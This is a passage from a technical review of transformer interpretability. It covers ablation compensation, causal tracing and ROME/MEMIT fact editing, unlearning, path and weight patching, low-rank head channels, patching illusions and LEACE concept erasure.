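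The intercept, own, is the contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is the response to the core. For one neuron in layer 38 of Gemma, the fitted values are about own = −0.2 and γ = −0.65.

| Dose given to the core | Contribution E |
|---|---|
| +1 (intact model) | −0.85 |
| +½ | −0.53 |
| 0 (no difference between true and false) | −0.20 |
| −½ | +0.13 |
| −1 (partner's activation) | +0.45 |

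In the intact model, this neuron pushes the output away from the right answer. That push shrinks as the core's signal weakens, and below a dose of about −0.3 the neuron pushes toward the right answer. An experimenter who saw only the first and last rows might think the network had activated a backup component. The line is an approximation. The neuron's measured contributions at the two ends, averaged over true and false statements, were about −1.07 and +0.54.

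Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay. A counterweight can look idle. For one neuron in Mistral, own is 0.095 and γ is −0.093, so its fitted contribution is almost zero in the intact model, 0.095 at dose 0 and 0.19 at dose −1. On this account, the neuron responds to the core all the time, but the two terms happen to cancel in the intact model, so it would look like a spare that switches on after an ablation.

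### How strong is the evidence for the line?

Of 81 later directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the contributions at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The out-of-sample R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 across the four models. This is evidence against a switch that stays off until the core's signal is gone, because with such a switch the Gemma neuron would still contribute −0.85 at a dose of +½, not −0.53. They acknowledge that the test can't rule out other smooth curves.

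The line holds only for doses between −1 and +1, the range that normal activations cover. Below −1 the response levels off, and only ten of the 68 directions still follow their lines. Many ordinary zero ablations fall outside this range, so the line can't predict their effects exactly.

Directions whose input weights aligned better with the core's output vector also tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. Virtual weights measure this same kind of coupling. However, the alignment predicted a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicted the slope, so it isn't specific evidence about compensation.

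All of this comes from one preprint and mostly from one task. Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions because their output weights promote or suppress words for truth or falsehood, so the share of 68 out of 81 is weak evidence about components in general. They also tested the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the line, all as counterweights.

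The disagreement with Rushing and Nanda may be smaller than it looks. Like counterweights, their erasing neurons oppose the head's output in the intact model and do so less when the head is ablated. If the dose from an ablation varies from token to token, that variation could also cause much of the noise they saw. This would be hard to test on ordinary text, because the dose is defined only for prompts that have a partner, and most text has none.

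Normalisation remains a separate cause. In the cases Ahmad and colleagues checked, it explained at most 4.5% of the change in a direction's contribution, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest. But Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's activation with another one instead of deleting it, and a replacement doesn't necessarily shorten the stream. They accept that normalisation matters when a component is deleted.

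### Recovery from a rotation

Later layers can also offset a change to the stream itself. In the single-author preprint *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) rotated a small component of the stream about an eighth of the way through ten instruction-tuned models. This component consists of the roughly four dimensions along which the stream differs most between prompts once the direction of the predicted token is set aside.

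The rotation turned the component by 101.7° on average. By the penultimate layer, the component was just 0.19 to 1.72° from its original direction in the seven dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Recovery was slightly weaker in three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs. In those models, the component was still off by 1.76 to 4.70° on prompts with short answers, and by up to about 30° on a more varied set of prompts.

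Guda describes this as repair by later layers, but dilution could produce some of it. Suppose the component has a length of 1 when it is rotated, and later layers add 4 along the original direction without responding to the rotation. The angle would shrink from 101.7° to about 14°. Later layers would have to add about 28 to bring it within 2°, and about 280 to bring it within 0.2°. The length of GPT-2 XL's stream grows only fivefold between layers 5 and 41, so dilution is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But we can't tell from the angles alone how much of the recovery is an active correction.

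Models can recover from changes to this component, but they can't absorb every early change. Rotating the component changed the next-token probabilities by only about 0.05 nats (here, a measure of how far two distributions differ) on average. Scrambling the directions in the large remainder of the stream changed them by 2.8 nats. The difference matters for steering, where the aim is for an early change to survive to the output.

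### What can an ablation show about a layer?

If ablating a layer ruins an answer, the model's output depended on that layer, unless the replacement value itself caused the damage. An ablation that does little harm is harder to interpret. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary circuits in which an early component writes x. In the first, a later component writes −x whenever x is present, so the result is always zero. In the second, a later component writes x only when the early component doesn't, so the result is always x. Ablating the early component changes the result in neither circuit, even though what it writes reaches the output in the second.

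One can distinguish such cases by ablating the layer twice, once with all later components recomputed and once with their outputs and the normalisation frozen at their intact values. The frozen run gives the direct effect, and the difference between the runs shows how much the rest of the network changed its contribution. The direct effect isn't the layer's true importance either, because it counts in full a write that later MLPs routinely erase, and it is close to zero for an early layer whose output other layers depend on.

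Ablating components together can reveal substitutes that single ablations miss. Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then checking whether both got worse by the same amount. They did for most choices of heads, but when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal made the two logit gaps differ by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original gap. The circuit therefore left out parts of the network that can do the same job as the removed heads.

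Ablation can still find the most important components. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so these stand out even when compensation hides much of their effect. Ablation is less reliable for components on the borderline of importance, because some may have better substitutes than others.

It is much harder to assign a fixed importance to a layer or head. In the example with heads A and B, assuming that the MLP doesn't respond to B, ablating B has an effect of 0.5 while A is working but 1.5 once A is removed. B's measured importance triples even though its weights are the same in both cases.

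## Does finding where a fact is processed show which layer to edit?

In causal tracing, the experimenter damages a model's input, then restores one activation to its original value to see whether the right answer comes back. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used this method to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, then rewrote facts by changing weights at that depth. If layers were modules, the natural way to correct a wrong fact would be to find the layer that holds it and change that layer.

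### How causal tracing works

GPT-2 XL completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To trace this fact, the experimenter runs the model three times.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the experimenter saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle". The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
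3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter overwrites one activation, at one layer and token, with its value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point normally.

The tracing effect of that activation is the probability it wins back:

tracing effect = P(Seattle, restored run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 (of 48), at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring it at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a large effect, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there.

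They also restored the outputs of the MLPs and the attention sublayers separately. At the last token of the subject, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. One sublayer adds little to the stream, so in these tests they restored about ten neighbouring layers at a time. A result for "layer 15" therefore describes a block of layers centred on layer 15.

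From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs detect the subject and add stored information about it to the stream at the last token of its name. In their account, attention heads in higher layers then copy the relevant part to the end of the prompt.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the output matrix W of a single MLP. ROME treats W as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the list of the MLP's neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value Wk is what the MLP writes to the stream. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes three steps.

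1. It computes the subject's key, k*, as an average over texts in which random words precede the name.
2. It searches by gradient descent for a value v* that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP wrote it at that token. A penalty discourages values that change how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes W so that k* produces v*:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

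The matrix C describes which keys are common in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, which is small if k has little in common with k*. If C is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, the output for a key with a cosine of 0.1 to k* shifts a tenth as much as the output for k*.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of false statements to edit into a model. In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one almost every time, and 96.4% of the time when the prompt was rephrased. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

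They then tried edits at many combinations of layer and token. On average, edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and carried over to rephrased prompts best around layer 18, close to where tracing effects were large. They concluded that they had found where the model stores facts. The success of the edits seemed to confirm the tracing they had used to choose where to edit.

Finding where a fact is processed doesn't necessarily show which layer to edit, because an edit can succeed in a layer that never held the original fact. Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any of the middle MLPs.

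### Spreading an edit over several layers

MEMIT, the successor to ROME, relies directly on the shared stream. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) reasoned that if each MLP only adds to a running sum, adding a new fact can be split across several of them. MEMIT first finds the change needed in the stream after the last layer to be edited. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, they chose to edit layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after editing each layer, because each edit changes the input to later layers.

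After 10,000 edits to GPT-J with MEMIT, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time. With ROME, which made the edits one after another in a single layer, it did so 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) suggests that editing a single layer is less stable because a model stores each fact in several layers. But thousands of changes to one matrix would interfere with one another wherever the model stored the original facts. MEMIT, which edits several layers, also eventually damaged the model when it made edits one at a time, though it performed better than ROME on most measures.

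### Does tracing predict which edits succeed?

Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing results averaged across facts. Those averages can agree even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help anyone edit it, so *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing one fact at a time.

They selected 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already knew. MEMIT and ROME usually edit this model somewhere in layers 3 to 9, but many facts had their largest tracing effects elsewhere, for example in layers 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers, from the first to the last. They measured success with a rewrite score, the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

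rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

If tracing shows where to edit, facts with larger tracing effects at layer 6 should be easier to rewrite there. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. ROME still rewrote facts successfully, with an average rewrite score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last.

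They also used regression to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The 94.7% probably reflects the failure of a single layer. The regression's reported errors imply that the average score at layer 28, the last layer, must have been close to zero. If the other eight layers all score above 96%, there is little variation among them to explain. The figure therefore shows that the last layer is a poor choice for editing, but says little about how to choose among the rest. The −0.13 is also hard to interpret, because almost every edit at layer 6 succeeded and the scores there varied little.

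Other measures of success are more informative about those layers because they leave plenty of variation for tracing to explain. When Hase and colleagues scored the edits on rephrased prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. On similar subjects that the edits should not have changed, layer explained 1.1% and tracing added 0.5 points. The claim that layer matters far more than tracing is therefore weaker on these measures, but tracing still adds little.

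Hase and colleagues found much the same in GPT-2 XL, with a second set of facts, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero. Because most facts might be so spread out across layers that every edit affects part of them, the team also examined the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing added only 0.2 points for those facts.

*KnowledgeDebugger* reports peak tracing effects at layers 12, 16 and 20 of GPT-2 XL for three differently worded prompts asking for the location of the Eiffel Tower. If rewording a question moves the peak by eight layers, the peak can't be the one place where the model stores the answer, though it may show where the model processes that particular question.

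### A task in which tracing helped

Tracing measures how far the true answer recovers when the prompt is noisy, whereas inserting a false fact means promoting a false answer on a normal prompt. Hase and colleagues designed four other tasks to be closer to tracing, and tried each with ROME, MEMIT and ordinary fine-tuning of either one layer or five neighbouring layers.

| Task | Prompt | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added, in percentage points |
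|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Normal | Promote a false answer | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Promote the answer that the model gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Suppress the true answer | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Promote the true answer | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Noisy subject | Promote the true answer | 3.2 |

Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which has the same prompt and goal as tracing. With fine-tuning of five layers, the variation explained rose from 63.4% to 66.6%. This gain is too large to be chance, but an editor would still do better to use one good layer for all facts than to choose a layer for each fact by tracing. Fact forcing also has little practical use, since nobody needs a model that answers correctly from very noisy input.

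Hase and colleagues concluded that causal tracing and editing address different questions: which activations carry information about a fact while the model runs, and which weights to change to make the model give another answer. They didn't dismiss tracing, which had helped to identify the last token of the subject and the role of the MLPs there. But on their account, a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer held the fact.

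### An explanation from the shared stream

Hase and colleagues suggest that edits can work in layers where tracing finds little because "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit to one layer could then override what other layers contribute.

The residual stream could explain this. Suppose a head in layer 18 copies information from the stream at "Needle" to the end of the prompt. Adding a vector to that stream at layer 5 changes the head's input in the same way as adding it at layer 13, if the layers in between don't react to the vector and we ignore normalisation. This holds even if the model put the original fact on the stream at layer 8.

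On this interpretation, depth matters because an edit has to come before the components that will read it. This accounts well for ROME's failure at the last layer. ROME sets what the MLP writes at the subject's last token, but after layer 28 no heads remain to carry that output to the end of the prompt, so no value of v* could change the answer. Editing at layer 1 still gave a rewrite score above 96%, even though the model has hardly begun to combine the parts of the name by then, so the lower limit on depth can't be strict.

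Hase and colleagues saw a problem with their own hypothesis that many layers could hold the same fact. If it were true, layers should be interchangeable, but swapping them can badly damage a model. They cited a 2021 study of BERT by Zhao, Pascual and colleagues as evidence of this damage, while Meng and colleagues had cited the same study as evidence that layer order hardly matters. The later swapping experiments described above suggest that both groups were partly right, because the effect of a swap depends on where the layers are in the model.

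Another possible explanation is that ROME forces the new answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. ROME searches for v* by running the rest of the model, so it may find a vector strong enough to do this. *KnowledgeDebugger* reports a possible example. When the unedited GPT-2 XL was asked where Elon Musk was born, the logit lens showed the first sign of South Africa at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already the top prediction at layer 24. The edited answer evidently developed differently from the original one, though a single example can't show how common this is.

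One could test the shared-stream explanation by adding the change that ROME makes at one layer to the subject's stream at many other depths, then blocking individual later heads from reading it. If the explanation is right, the same heads should carry the new answer wherever the change is added, and the change should have no effect when added after the last of them. If each depth needs a different vector and different heads, changes at different layers do not feed into the same computation. Because directions drift with depth, the experimenter should try rotating the vector to match each layer before drawing that conclusion.

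### Newer models

Tracing finds a similar location in newer models. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. The diffusion models start with a fully masked answer and fill in its tokens over several steps, and each token can draw on text on both sides. In all four models, early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token had large tracing effects.

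In LLaDA and Dream, edits also worked best at that token. They succeeded across a broad range of layers, most strongly in the early to middle ones. These overlapped with the layers tracing identified but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing edits directly. This is weaker evidence against using tracing to choose layers than the result of Hase and colleagues, because Park and Jo compared averages across layers and didn't test whether tracing predicts the best layer for a particular fact.

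Edits in the right location could still fail. When the new answer was several tokens long, they failed much more often in the diffusion models than in the others. Park and Jo had optimised each edit for a fully masked answer, but the model also had to continue from partly filled ones. Including partly filled answers in the optimisation restored much of the performance without moving the edit.

*Moir* (2026), which presents an editing method, still uses average tracing effects to choose six neighbouring layers. In Llama 3.1 8B the effect peaked at layer 4, and the method edits layers 2 to 7. *CounterMoral* (2026) instead applies ROME at a software library's default layer, without tracing. Average tracing effects can still be a reasonable starting point, since Hase and colleagues showed only that tracing adds little for individual facts.

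Outside factual recall, *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports that restricting edits to a causally important band of layers helped in a Qwen model and hurt in a Gemma model. The study proposed that narrow edits work when the direction for the unwanted behaviour is nearly at right angles to the direction for style. The cosine between them was about 0.12 in Qwen and 0.52 in Gemma. By that explanation, OLMo 3, with a cosine of 0.07, should have behaved like Qwen, but it behaved like Gemma. Restricting edits to the layers found by localisation can therefore help, but the study found no reliable way to predict when.

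### Overwriting a fact and removing it

An edit meant only to change the model's answer can override the old information and leave it in the model. That isn't enough for removing dangerous or private information, because another prompt might bring it back. Where the edit is made may therefore matter more for removal.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, distinguish two parts of factual recall. Fact-lookup MLPs add information about a subject to the stream, and extraction components later turn it into an answer. They argue that causal tracing and similar methods tend to pick out the extraction components, because these methods score components by their effect on the output. Editing the extraction components may stop the model from answering when it is asked in one way, but leave the information on the stream for other components to read.

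They therefore searched for the lookup stage by examining intermediate results. They trained probes to identify the sports of 1,567 athletes from the stream, and selected the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so they first found the components that wrote the answer directly, then the MLPs that contributed most through those components.

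Guo and colleagues fine-tuned only the selected parts of Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, and compared the results with edits to parts chosen by causal tracing, edits to randomly chosen parts, and unrestricted edits. Most of the selections contained the same number of parameters. When they changed individual athletes' sports, accuracy in choosing the new answer to multiple-choice questions was more than 40 percentage points higher with edits to the lookup MLPs than with any of the others. On CounterFact, edits to the lookup MLPs also carried over best to multiple-choice questions.

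In a harsher test, Guo and colleagues checked whether the edited models still held the old knowledge by retraining them on the true sports of half the athletes, then asking about the other half. If the edit had erased the information, retraining on some athletes should not have brought back the sports of others. The models recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs.

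Probes gave similar results. After Guo and colleagues edited models with the help of causal tracing, probes could still recover the original sport from early layers almost perfectly. This is weaker evidence than the retraining test, because the researchers had used similar probes to choose the lookup layers, and editing those layers would naturally affect the probe results.

The advantage did not appear in every test. When Guo and colleagues edited models to associate every athlete in one sport with golf, most choices of components worked about equally well. The retraining result also comes only from the edits to individual athletes. On CounterFact, none of the models recovered much after retraining, whichever components the researchers had edited.

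These results fit with those of Hase and colleagues. Guo and colleagues also found that edits guided by causal tracing often did no better than edits to the whole model. A different kind of localisation did help, by identifying the components that put the information on the stream. This is plausibly because the stream is shared, so removing information requires either acting before it gets there or dealing with every later component that reads it.

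### Patching weights to find the source

Causal tracing and activation patching can both attribute an effect to the wrong weights. An activation contains the results of earlier computations, so copying it into another run can make the component where it is copied appear responsible for what earlier components computed.

In the four-axis example, suppose fine-tuning doubles what layer 1 writes on axis 2, from 2 to 4, and changes nothing else. Layer 3 copies axis 2 to axis 4, so the output on axis 4 also rises from 2 to 4. If we copy layer 3's activation from the fine-tuned model into the original, the output rises to 4, and layer 3 appears to be responsible. If we copy layer 3's weights instead, nothing changes, because they are the same in both models. Copying layer 1's weights produces the whole change.

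Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, turned this idea into a method for finding the source of a behaviour that training has added. They compared a base model with a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. To obtain a common measure, they averaged the difference that an instruction makes to the fine-tuned model's stream, which gave a direction v at one layer. F is the similarity between v and a model's stream at that layer. They then copied the weights of one component c, either an attention head or an MLP neuron, into the base model and ran it on the same prompt:

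score(c) = (F(base with c's new weights) − F(base)) / (F(fine-tuned) − F(base))

A score of 1 means that that component's new weights alone reproduce the fine-tuned model's similarity to v, and 0 means that they have no effect. A model has too many neurons to test each one, so the researchers estimated their scores from gradients.

They report that components in shallow layers seem to carry the source of the change, attention heads in middle layers gather and route the signal, and later components use it to shape the response. They also used the scores to decide how to combine fine-tuned models component by component. This gave the best average performance among the methods they compared.

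Weight patching shows which weights account for a difference between two particular models, so it would not locate a capability that both already have. A component could also get a low score because its new weights work only together with another component's. Since F measures the stream's state at one layer, a high score doesn't guarantee that the model will follow instructions better.

Weight patching also hasn't settled the dispute over whether finding where a fact is processed shows where to edit it. To test this, someone could fine-tune a model on new facts and use weight patching to score how responsible each component is for each fact. They could then edit the highest-scoring components in one group of models and equally large random sets of components in another. If the scores predicted which edits survived rephrasing and retraining, weight patching would succeed where causal tracing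 failed.

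## If the layer is not the right unit to intervene on, what is?

Causal tracing scores the activation at a site, and weight patching scores a head or neuron. In both methods, the experimenter chooses a unit of intervention before the experiment starts. A whole layer is a poor choice because it makes many unrelated changes to the stream. Four tests help to compare the alternatives:

1. Specificity: changing the unit changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.
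2. Completeness: after the change, no other route carries the old information to the output.
3. Stability: the unit means the same thing on different inputs.
4. Reachability: the changed state is one that the model could reach by itself on some input.

In the four-axis example, the embedding puts a 2 on axis 1. Suppose we set axis 2 to 5 just before layer 3. The change is specific because it alters only what later layers read from axis 2. It is complete because nothing else supplies axis 4, and stable because axis 2 always holds a copy of axis 1 at that point. But the resulting state is unreachable, because no embedding could produce a 2 on axis 1 and a 5 on axis 2 together.

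Interventions often put a model in a state that no input would produce. This happens, for example, when the model always changes two quantities together and the intervention changes only one. How much this matters depends on the purpose. It is a problem for someone trying to explain the model, because the model's behaviour in such a state may have little to do with its normal behaviour. Someone trying to remove dangerous knowledge cares more about removing all of it.

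### The whole stream at one site

The least selective option is to replace the entire stream at one layer and token with the stream from another run. If we overwrite the stream at "France" with one from a sentence about China, we change the country, but also everything else earlier layers have written there, such as the word's grammatical role and information from the preceding text.

The copy also doesn't block information from flowing through the streams at other tokens. A site doesn't have a fixed meaning either, since rewording a question can move the largest tracing effect by several layers. The copied vector at least comes from a real run, though the streams around it come from a different one. Whole-stream patching is therefore a reasonable way to search for where a difference between two prompts passes through the network, but a poor way to change only one thing.

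### Heads, MLPs and neurons

A single component is smaller, but what it does can depend on the task and on how one disables it. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compared two interventions on the output of each attention sublayer and each MLP at the last token of a prompt. One replaced the output with the same component's output on a similar prompt, and the other set it to zero. They measured the damage with

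index = E[(Y − Y′)²] / (2 Var(Y))

Here Y is the gap between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one, and Y′ is the gap after the intervention. The squared difference between the gaps for two unrelated prompts averages 2 Var(Y), so an index of 1 means the intervention changed the gap as much as replacing it with one from an unrelated prompt would. Guo, Du and Chen treat any value above 1 as a warning that the intervention has pushed the model into an abnormal state.

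Given "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", GPT-2 small's top answer was "Yahoo". Replacing the first MLP's output with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" to 95th place. Over 500 pairs of prompts about facts, replacing this MLP's output gave an index 2.3 times as high as zeroing it. Replacement ranked the MLP first of 24 sublayers, while zeroing ranked it ninth. Wrong information from this MLP does more harm than no information, so an experimenter who only zeroed components would underestimate its importance.

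The researchers tested what information the two sublayers carry by using replacement prompts that shared either the subject or the relation with the original. The first MLP's index fell from 0.214 to 0.081 when the relation was the same, but only to 0.172 when the subject was the same, so it seems to carry mainly the kind of question, such as who owns something or where it is. By contrast, the index of the attention sublayer in layer 9 fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the subject was the same and hardly changed when the relation was the same.

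These descriptions hold for factual questions at the last token. Guo, Du and Chen present them as roles under a particular task and intervention, not as fixed labels for the components. Changing the first MLP also changes what much of the network above it does. When the researchers held the late attention and MLP outputs at their original values, 82% of the damage from changing the first MLP disappeared.

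Some components do better on specificity. The one or two core neurons that Ahmad and colleagues identified carried more than half of a model's preference between true and false. But many other neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, and later components compensate for interventions on any single head, which makes completeness hard to achieve.

### Paths between two components

Several later components may read what a head writes. Path patching lets an experimenter change what just one of them receives. Suppose A and B are two prompts, and we want to know how much an early component, the sender, affects the answer through its direct connection to a later one, the receiver.

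1. Run the model on both prompts and save what every component writes.
2. Run it on A again with the sender's output from B, but hold all the components between sender and receiver at their saved values from A. Save what the receiver now writes.
3. Run the model on A once more, insert that new output at the receiver, and let everything after it respond normally.

If the sender writes w_A on one prompt and w_B on the other, the receiver in step 2 reads x + (w_B − w_A), while every other component still reads x. Wang and colleagues used this method to trace the indirect-object circuit backwards from the answer.

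In the four-axis example, path patching can change what one later layer reads from layer 1 without changing what another reads from it. Suppose prompt A has an embedding of 2, prompt B has an embedding of 5, and we patch values from B into a run on A. Patching the path from layer 1 to layer 3 makes layer 3 read 5 and write 5 on axis 4, while layer 4 still reads 2 on axis 2 and erases it. Patching the path from layer 1 to layer 4 instead makes layer 4 subtract 5 from an axis that holds 2, which leaves −3. Layer 4 always leaves zero there in normal operation, so path patching can create states that the model never reaches on its own.

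Intervening on a path is very specific, but by design it leaves every other route open. There are also a great many paths. The 144 heads in GPT-2 small form 9,504 pairs with one head in an earlier layer than the other, and the later head can use the earlier head's output in its queries, keys or values.

Virtual weights alone can be misleading about which paths are important. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson tried to find the important paths by expanding a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output logits. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promoted the token "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training text. The researchers call such connections interference weights, which arise because the model has to fit many connections through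 a narrow residual stream.

Turner, Wu and Batson measured how much removing a virtual weight changes the output (its effectiveness) and how much removing it worsens the prediction (its helpfulness). Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But almost half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, so discarding the interference would still leave tens of millions of connections to interpret in a one-layer model.

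Studying one path alone can be misleading, even when that path has a real effect. For example, the strongest positive weights into a feature for line breaks came from the token's position in the text. Position also had a nearly opposite effect on this feature through attention, so the two contributions added up to a roughly constant number. Changing only one of the two paths would produce a large effect that never occurs in normal use. An experimenter can patch a path during a run, but can't remove just one virtual weight by editing the original parameters, because each virtual weight is a product of matrices that also determine many other virtual weights.

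### Low-rank channels between heads

A head's output has many dimensions, but a later head may use only one or two of them. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for these narrow channels in GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M. They began with coupling scores for whole heads, like those Wang later computed for seven models, but heads known to work together didn't reliably score higher than random ones. This is compatible with Wang's results, because if most pairs of heads have unusual scores, you can't use an unusual score to pick out the few pairs that matter for a task.

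Merullo and colleagues therefore split each head into simpler parts. Write M for the product of a head's value and output matrices, which turns what the head reads into what it writes. In GPT-2 small, singular value decomposition expresses M as a sum of 64 terms:

M = s_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + s_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + s_64 u_64 v_64ᵀ

Each term reads along one direction, v, and writes along another, u, with strength s. Scoring the terms separately gave much clearer results. For one head in layer 8, a single term scored five standard deviations above the average for the head's terms.

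That head is one of four that stop a name mover from copying the repeated name in the indirect-object task. Merullo and colleagues measured the heads' effect as the name mover's attention to the right name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Setting the strength s of the best-scoring term in one head to zero generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14%, but hardly changed it for one of the four heads.

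They then replaced a head's whole output in 200 sentences with a vector along the writing direction u, and varied the vector's length and sign. At one end of the range, the name mover avoided whichever name came first, and at the other end it avoided whichever came second. The channel therefore carries a position, and the same vector works for any pair of names. The researchers took this vector from the weights, so the names couldn't have influenced it. Random heads and other terms of the same head didn't have this effect.

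The paper describes a three-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's activations that controls which item the model selects from longer lists. As a list grows, its items crowd this subspace, and the model recalls the right one less reliably. Changing the activations or weights based on this mechanism often raised accuracy on a list-recall task by more than 20%.

This is strong evidence for specificity and stability on these tasks. The evidence for completeness is weaker, because removing one term leaves most of the signal in place. Low-rank channels may not exist for every pair of heads. Merullo and colleagues found them where one head affects another's queries or values, but not where previous-token heads affect the keys of induction heads.

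### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Researchers often find a direction by training it, that is, by searching for the one whose patches best change the model's answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that such a patch can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't use. An example close to theirs needs only three numbers. For an input x, suppose a network holds

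h = (x, 0, x), with output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first number contains the input, but no later computation uses it. The second would change the output if it were nonzero, but it is zero on every input. The third contains the input and determines the output.

Now we run the network on x = 2 and patch in the value from a run on x = 6, but only along the direction halfway between the first two axes, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The patch adds 2 to each of the first two numbers, so h changes from (2, 0, 2) to (4, 2, 2). The output becomes 2·2 + 2 = 6, exactly what the network would produce for x = 6. But the third number, which normally carries the information, is still 2. The patch worked by using the difference in the first number, which has no effect on the output, to activate a normally dormant pathway through the second.

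Makelov, Lange and Nanda reported this effect in the indirect-object task and in factual recall. They also connected it to weight edits like ROME's. This connection would help explain why an edit can succeed in a layer that causal tracing doesn't identify.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, arguing that the definition of an illusion is so broad that it would also rule out intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions that appeared in practice to how Makelov, Lange and Nanda had trained and evaluated their directions.

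Even if the definition is too broad, the three-number example shows that a successful patch alone isn't enough evidence. A simple check is to drop the part of the direction that no later component reads, then patch again. In the example, this leaves only the second axis, where both runs have a zero, so the patch does nothing. Another check is whether the patched values occur on real inputs. The inhibition channel in *Talking Heads* does better on this check than the example, because the heads' outputs already fall on both sides of zero along it in ordinary sentences.

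### Erasing a concept at every layer

Later layers can also restore what a patch to one direction at one site removed. In the four-axis example, clearing axis 2 before layer 1 achieves nothing, because layer 1 then copies the value from axis 1 into axis 2. Erasing a concept therefore requires dealing with every layer that might write it again.

Belrose and other researchers developed a method for this in *LEACE* (2023). It replaces each stream vector x with Px + b, with P and b chosen so that no coordinate of the result has any covariance with the concept:

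Cov(Px + b, z) = 0

Here z is the concept's label, such as whether a word is a noun. If this condition holds, no linear classifier can predict the label better than one that ignores the input. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) explains that many transformations satisfy the condition, and that LEACE picks the one that distorts the vectors least.

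An older method, INLP, often had to delete several dozen dimensions to reach the same guarantee, so an earlier study using it could edit only one layer. Because LEACE does less damage, Belrose and colleagues could apply it at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit P and b for the first layer, scrub its input, run the model to the next layer, and fit again on the altered vectors. They refit at each layer because each edit shifts the vectors that later layers receive, so erasers fitted in advance on the unedited model might miss part of the concept.

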